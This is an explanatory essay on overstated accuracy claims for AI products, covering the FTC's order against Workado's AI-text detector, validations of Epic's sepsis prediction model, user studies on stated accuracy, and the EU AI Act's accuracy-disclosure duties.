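Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold its AI-text detector mainly to marketers, students and other writers. Users pasted in a text, and the detector coloured each sentence red, orange or green according to how likely it was to be AI-written. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised until June 2024 that the detector was 98% or 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also told customers it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

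Workado had not trained the detector. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from tests on academic text. Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing, and the company never tested the detector on such text.

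The students had done so, and their results were public. The model's best accuracy was 74.5% on a mix of human- and AI-written non-academic text. It correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The second figure, 53.2%, became better known. It is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, but the FTC's press release gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". A coin toss would catch about as many AI-written texts, but it would also wrongly flag half of the human-written ones. If both figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. The table shows how such a detector would perform on different mixes of text.

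| Share of texts written by AI | Overall accuracy | "AI" verdicts that are right | "Human" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 58% | 95% |
| 50% | 75% | 93% | 67% |
| 90% | 57% | 99% | 19% |

No mix of human and AI-written texts would produce the advertised 98% accuracy, since even purely human texts would give only 96%. But the harm to users depends on what they submit. A marketer who checks mostly AI-written drafts could trust nearly every "AI" verdict but hardly any "human" one. A teacher whose students rarely use AI could mostly trust the "human" verdicts, but about four in ten of the teacher's accusations would be against innocent students.

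These users also differ in how easily they could discover the problem. The marketer knows which drafts came from an AI and can see when the detector misses one. If it caught 98% of AI-written texts, as advertised, it would miss two or more out of ten only about 2% of the time. At 53.2%, it would do so about 98% of the time, so ten drafts would be enough to expose the overstatement. The teacher usually doesn't know who wrote an essay and could go on believing the advertised figure for years.

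### What the FTC ordered

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC issued its *Decision and Order* on 21 August 2025. For 20 years, the company may not make claims about how well its products detect AI-generated content unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It must also send the FTC yearly compliance reports for the first few years. The order includes no fine or refund, but violating it could cost the company up to $53,088 each time.

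The record-keeping rules most directly address the cause of the false claim. When Workado relies on a test, it must keep documents that explain where the test data came from and why the data suit the expected uses. It must also keep any tables that break down the detector's errors by type, which would have shown the difference between 74.5% and 53.2%.

Customers may not see any of this. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website. The FTC declined both requests. The FTC's earlier *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement to post online a summary of the evidence for any claim. The final order has no such requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it.

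Workado must email its subscribers that the FTC found no proof for the 98% claim and that the company has stopped making it. The prescribed message includes neither the 74.5% nor the 53.2% figure, so subscribers get no figure to replace the old one. In the first speed-dating experiment, people who read no accuracy figure followed the model about as much as those who read 60% or 70%. If the same is true here, withdrawing the claim could reduce reliance to a moderate level, but nobody has checked.

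### The sepsis model and its 0.63

Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, much lower than the developer had reported.

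Hospital Pharmacy Europe, a trade publication, reported that the manufacturer had claimed the model could identify 76% to 83% of sepsis cases, but that the true figure was 63%. The publication misread the measure, the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that assigns scores at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. A drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 therefore means that the model lost at least half of its advantage over chance.

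The area under the curve does not depend on the risk score at which a hospital sounds an alert. A hospital could catch every case by alerting on every patient, whatever that area is. Calculating how often alerts are right requires choosing a cut-off for the risk score.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this for the model's second version, which Epic released in 2022. They studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and set the model's cut-off in each one so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases. The first three rows of the table come from their results, and the last two are derived from those three.

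| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 86% | 93% | 95% |
| Overall accuracy of never alerting | 96% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

A doctor who took 0.92 to mean "92% accurate" might think nearly every alert was right, when four in five were false. Oregon had a lower area under the curve than MetroHealth, but a larger share of its alerts were right because sepsis was more common there. Advertising overall accuracy would be no better, because a system that never sounded an alert would score highest. Doctors may still be right to check a patient whose risk is only 20%, because missing sepsis can be fatal.

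The developer reported an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version. Wong and colleagues found about the same or better in all four systems, so the developer's figures were not inflated. They also ran the first version in the background, and its area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a wider range for earlier tests of the first version, from 0.47 to 0.83. The 0.63 was therefore a fair warning, but neither it nor the developer's figures were a fixed property of the model.

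### Why the tests disagreed

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who worked on the 2021 test explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas his team used a different definition of when sepsis begins. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis, but a warning is only useful if it comes before the doctors know.

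Wong and colleagues give another possible reason. The first version used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A high score after such an order improves the measured accuracy but gives the doctor no new information.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a case. The table above treats each hospital visit as one case. When Wong and colleagues treated every score as a separate prediction and asked whether sepsis followed within four hours, the second version's area under the curve fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the cut-off were followed by sepsis within that time. These figures all describe the same model on the same patients, so a hospital that reads only "0.85" cannot tell how many false alarms to expect.

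### What hospitals and nurses did

By August 2025, four years after the critical test, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second. The product stayed in use despite the bad result, but doctors may have stopped relying on it, because a hospital can leave a model running while its staff ignore the alerts.

Staff did sometimes object to the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused them in April 2020 after nurses reported too many. This was early in the covid pandemic, when the patients had changed and staff were so overstretched that even accurate alerts could be a burden. There is no evidence that an accuracy figure from Epic had raised the nurses' expectations.

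Neither the Workado case nor the sepsis studies compared people who had read the advertised figures with people who had read a lower figure or none, so they cannot show whether the figures changed anyone's behaviour. They do show that a company can overstate a product's accuracy without inventing a number.

### An email assistant that was right half the time

Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested whether an honest warning reduces people's disappointment when an AI is less accurate than they expected. Their assistant highlighted meeting requests in emails and offered to add them to the user's calendar. They made it right on 10 of 20 emails so that it would fall short of the roughly 75% accuracy that people in earlier trials had expected.

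The researchers tried three ways of preparing people. An accuracy indicator showed a half-filled gauge labeled 50%. An explanation gave four example sentences and the assistant's decision on each. A slider let people choose whether the assistant made more or fewer detections.

In the first study, people tried the assistant on four emails, saw one of six combinations of these designs, and then rated how well they expected it to work. Of the 150 people recruited, 116 passed an attention check. People who had seen the indicator expected the assistant to be right about 68% of the time, compared with about 79% for those who had not seen it. The indicator lowered expectations, but they remained well above the 50% it displayed. Everyone in the comparison group had seen the explanation, which may have raised their expectations, so the 11-point gap does not measure the effect of the indicator against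 no information.

In the second study, 325 of the 400 people recruited handled all 20 emails with the assistant's help. The assistant came in two versions, both right on half of the emails. One made eight false detections and missed two requests, while the other made two false detections and missed eight requests.

| | Many false detections | Many missed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy people perceived afterwards | 71% | 58% |
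| Acceptance, all participants (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 5.12 |
| Acceptance with no preparation | 6.02 | 4.56 |
| Acceptance after one of the three designs | 5.57 | 5.23 |

People had a higher opinion of the version that highlighted too much. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that a false highlight is easy to ignore, whereas after a missed request people have to read carefully and schedule the meeting by hand. According to the published error counts, the first version's emails contained seven real requests and the second's contained 13, so people with the second version also had more meetings to arrange.

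Preparation significantly raised acceptance only for the version that missed many requests. One would expect it to matter more there, since the other version came close to what people had hoped for. Preparation made no detectable difference to how well or how fast people handled the emails.

The evidence for the accuracy figure alone is weaker. Among people who used the version that missed many requests, acceptance fell during the task by 0.81 points for the 23 who were unprepared and by 0.29 for the 16 who had seen the indicator. The difference did not reach the usual threshold for significance (*p* < 0.1). Acceptance fell least, by 0.17 points, among people who had used the slider, which gives no accuracy figure. Some of the benefit may therefore come from feeling in control or from seeing the company as open, rather than from lower expectations.

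The study measured acceptance by averaging ratings such as whether people would use the assistant or recommend it. These ratings capture attitudes, so the study does not show that an honest figure changes reliance. No participant saw an inflated figure, either. The unprepared group formed its high expectations on its own, and people may blame a company less for those than for a false promise.

### Earnings estimates that drivers could check

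Outside the laboratory, people can often compare a forecast with what happens to them. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food for companies such as Uber and DoorDash. For up to seven days, the drivers used a tool at work that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. After each day, they reported their trust in the tool and their plans.

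The estimates came from other drivers' past earnings, and each driver saw them in one of four forms. The table gives average trust on a five-point scale. The final averages are adjusted for how the first day went.

| Form of the estimate | Trust before use | Trust at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One figure for the week | 3.34 | 3.59 |
| One figure for each day | 3.63 | 3.27 |
| Average with a low and a high figure | 4.18 | 3.52 |
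| The same range, worded as what "a driver" would earn | 3.37 | 3.21 |

Drivers who saw a plain range started with significantly more trust than those who saw a weekly figure, but by the end there were no significant differences between the four groups. The advantage may have worn off as drivers compared the estimates with their earnings. The study could also have missed a moderate difference, because each group had only about a dozen drivers and only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days. Drivers answered different survey questions before and after use, so the two columns do not show whether trust rose or fell.

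On days when drivers felt they had earned at least as much as the tool had estimated, they trusted it more and were more likely to keep using it. In Chen and colleagues' model, the effect on trust was about 0.4 points on the first day and had disappeared by the fifth. Drivers may have learned not to let a single bad day lower their trust, or the most disappointed ones may have left.

Cautious estimates did not always preserve drivers' trust. One of the seven drivers interviewed lost trust in the tool partly because its low figures seemed implausible, and another also found them too low. Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges paid attention to the high figure, so a range may raise expectations as well as lower them.

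Drivers felt that they had earned about the estimated amount on 49% of days, more on 23% and less on 28%. The researchers did not inflate any estimates, so whether a day fell short depended on the driver and the day, and a driver who has earned little may be inclined to distrust everything. The researchers also counted drivers who skipped the next day's survey as relying less, although those drivers may only have been busy.

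### Whether an inflated figure backfires

Kocielnik and colleagues started from expectation confirmation theory, in which satisfaction depends on the gap between what people expected and what they got. This suggests a "98% accurate" product should lose more goodwill than a "60% accurate" one when both are right 55% of the time. But people can also keep giving some weight to a high figure after they see the results, which would benefit the seller.

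A simple formula combines the two effects. Let *s* be the stated accuracy and *o* the observed accuracy. Suppose people keep a share *w* of the difference between them in their opinion of the product, and deduct *k* points for every point of disappointment. Their opinion is then

*o* + (*w* − *k*)(*s* − *o*).

If people give a product's claimed accuracy a weight of 0.2 (*w*) and its observed accuracy the remaining weight, they rate a product with an observed accuracy of 55% at 62 after a claim of 90% and at 56 after a claim of 60%. If they also deduct 0.3 points (*k*) for each percentage point by which the claim exceeds the observed accuracy, the ratings fall to 51.5 and 54.5. The larger claim leads to a lower rating than the smaller one only if *k* is larger than *w*.

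The experiments that come closest to testing whether people penalize overstated accuracy find no penalty. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, people read that a model was 60% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%. Those who had read 90% did not then rely on it detectably less than those who had read 60%. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers' study, people who had been told too high a reliability figure lowered their estimates to about the true value, not below it. Either people do not penalize the overstatement, or the penalty roughly cancels out the stated figure's remaining influence.

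These participants had no money at stake in the claim and had not chosen the product. Someone who paid Workado $49 a month, or who accused a student because of its detector, might react more strongly. They might also distrust the company's next figure even if it were true, which none of these experiments tested.

None of these studies shows lasting harm to trust. The speed-dating and email experiments ended within one session, and the drivers used their tool for a week. A better test would give some customers an inflated accuracy figure and others a correct one, let both groups use the product for months, and then offer them an improved version with a correct figure. If the group given the inflated figure used the improved version less, the overstatement would have done lasting damage.

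### Stating accuracy as a legal duty

The FTC order restricts what Workado may claim, but the company can comply by giving no accuracy figure. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers to disclose the accuracy of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. Under Article 15, the instructions for use must declare the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Under Article 13, they must also give the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

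As passed, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The original dates hold unless the European Parliament and the Council have adopted the change.

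A detector sold to marketers would probably fall outside the high-risk class. If the duty did apply, stating "98.3% accurate" would not satisfy it, because a drop in accuracy on non-academic text was foreseeable and the developers had already measured it. A sepsis model sold as a medical device would probably be covered, but its provider could still choose to state an area under the curve, which a doctor may mistake for a percentage of correct answers.

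Article 10 of the Act requires test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and that take account of the setting in which people will use it. But these articles do not set a measure of accuracy, a minimum number of test cases or a rule for what counts as one case. They also do not require an independent tester or separate figures for every kind of case. Two providers could therefore test the same sepsis model in good faith and declare quite different figures, because one counted each hospital visit as a case and the other counted each prediction.
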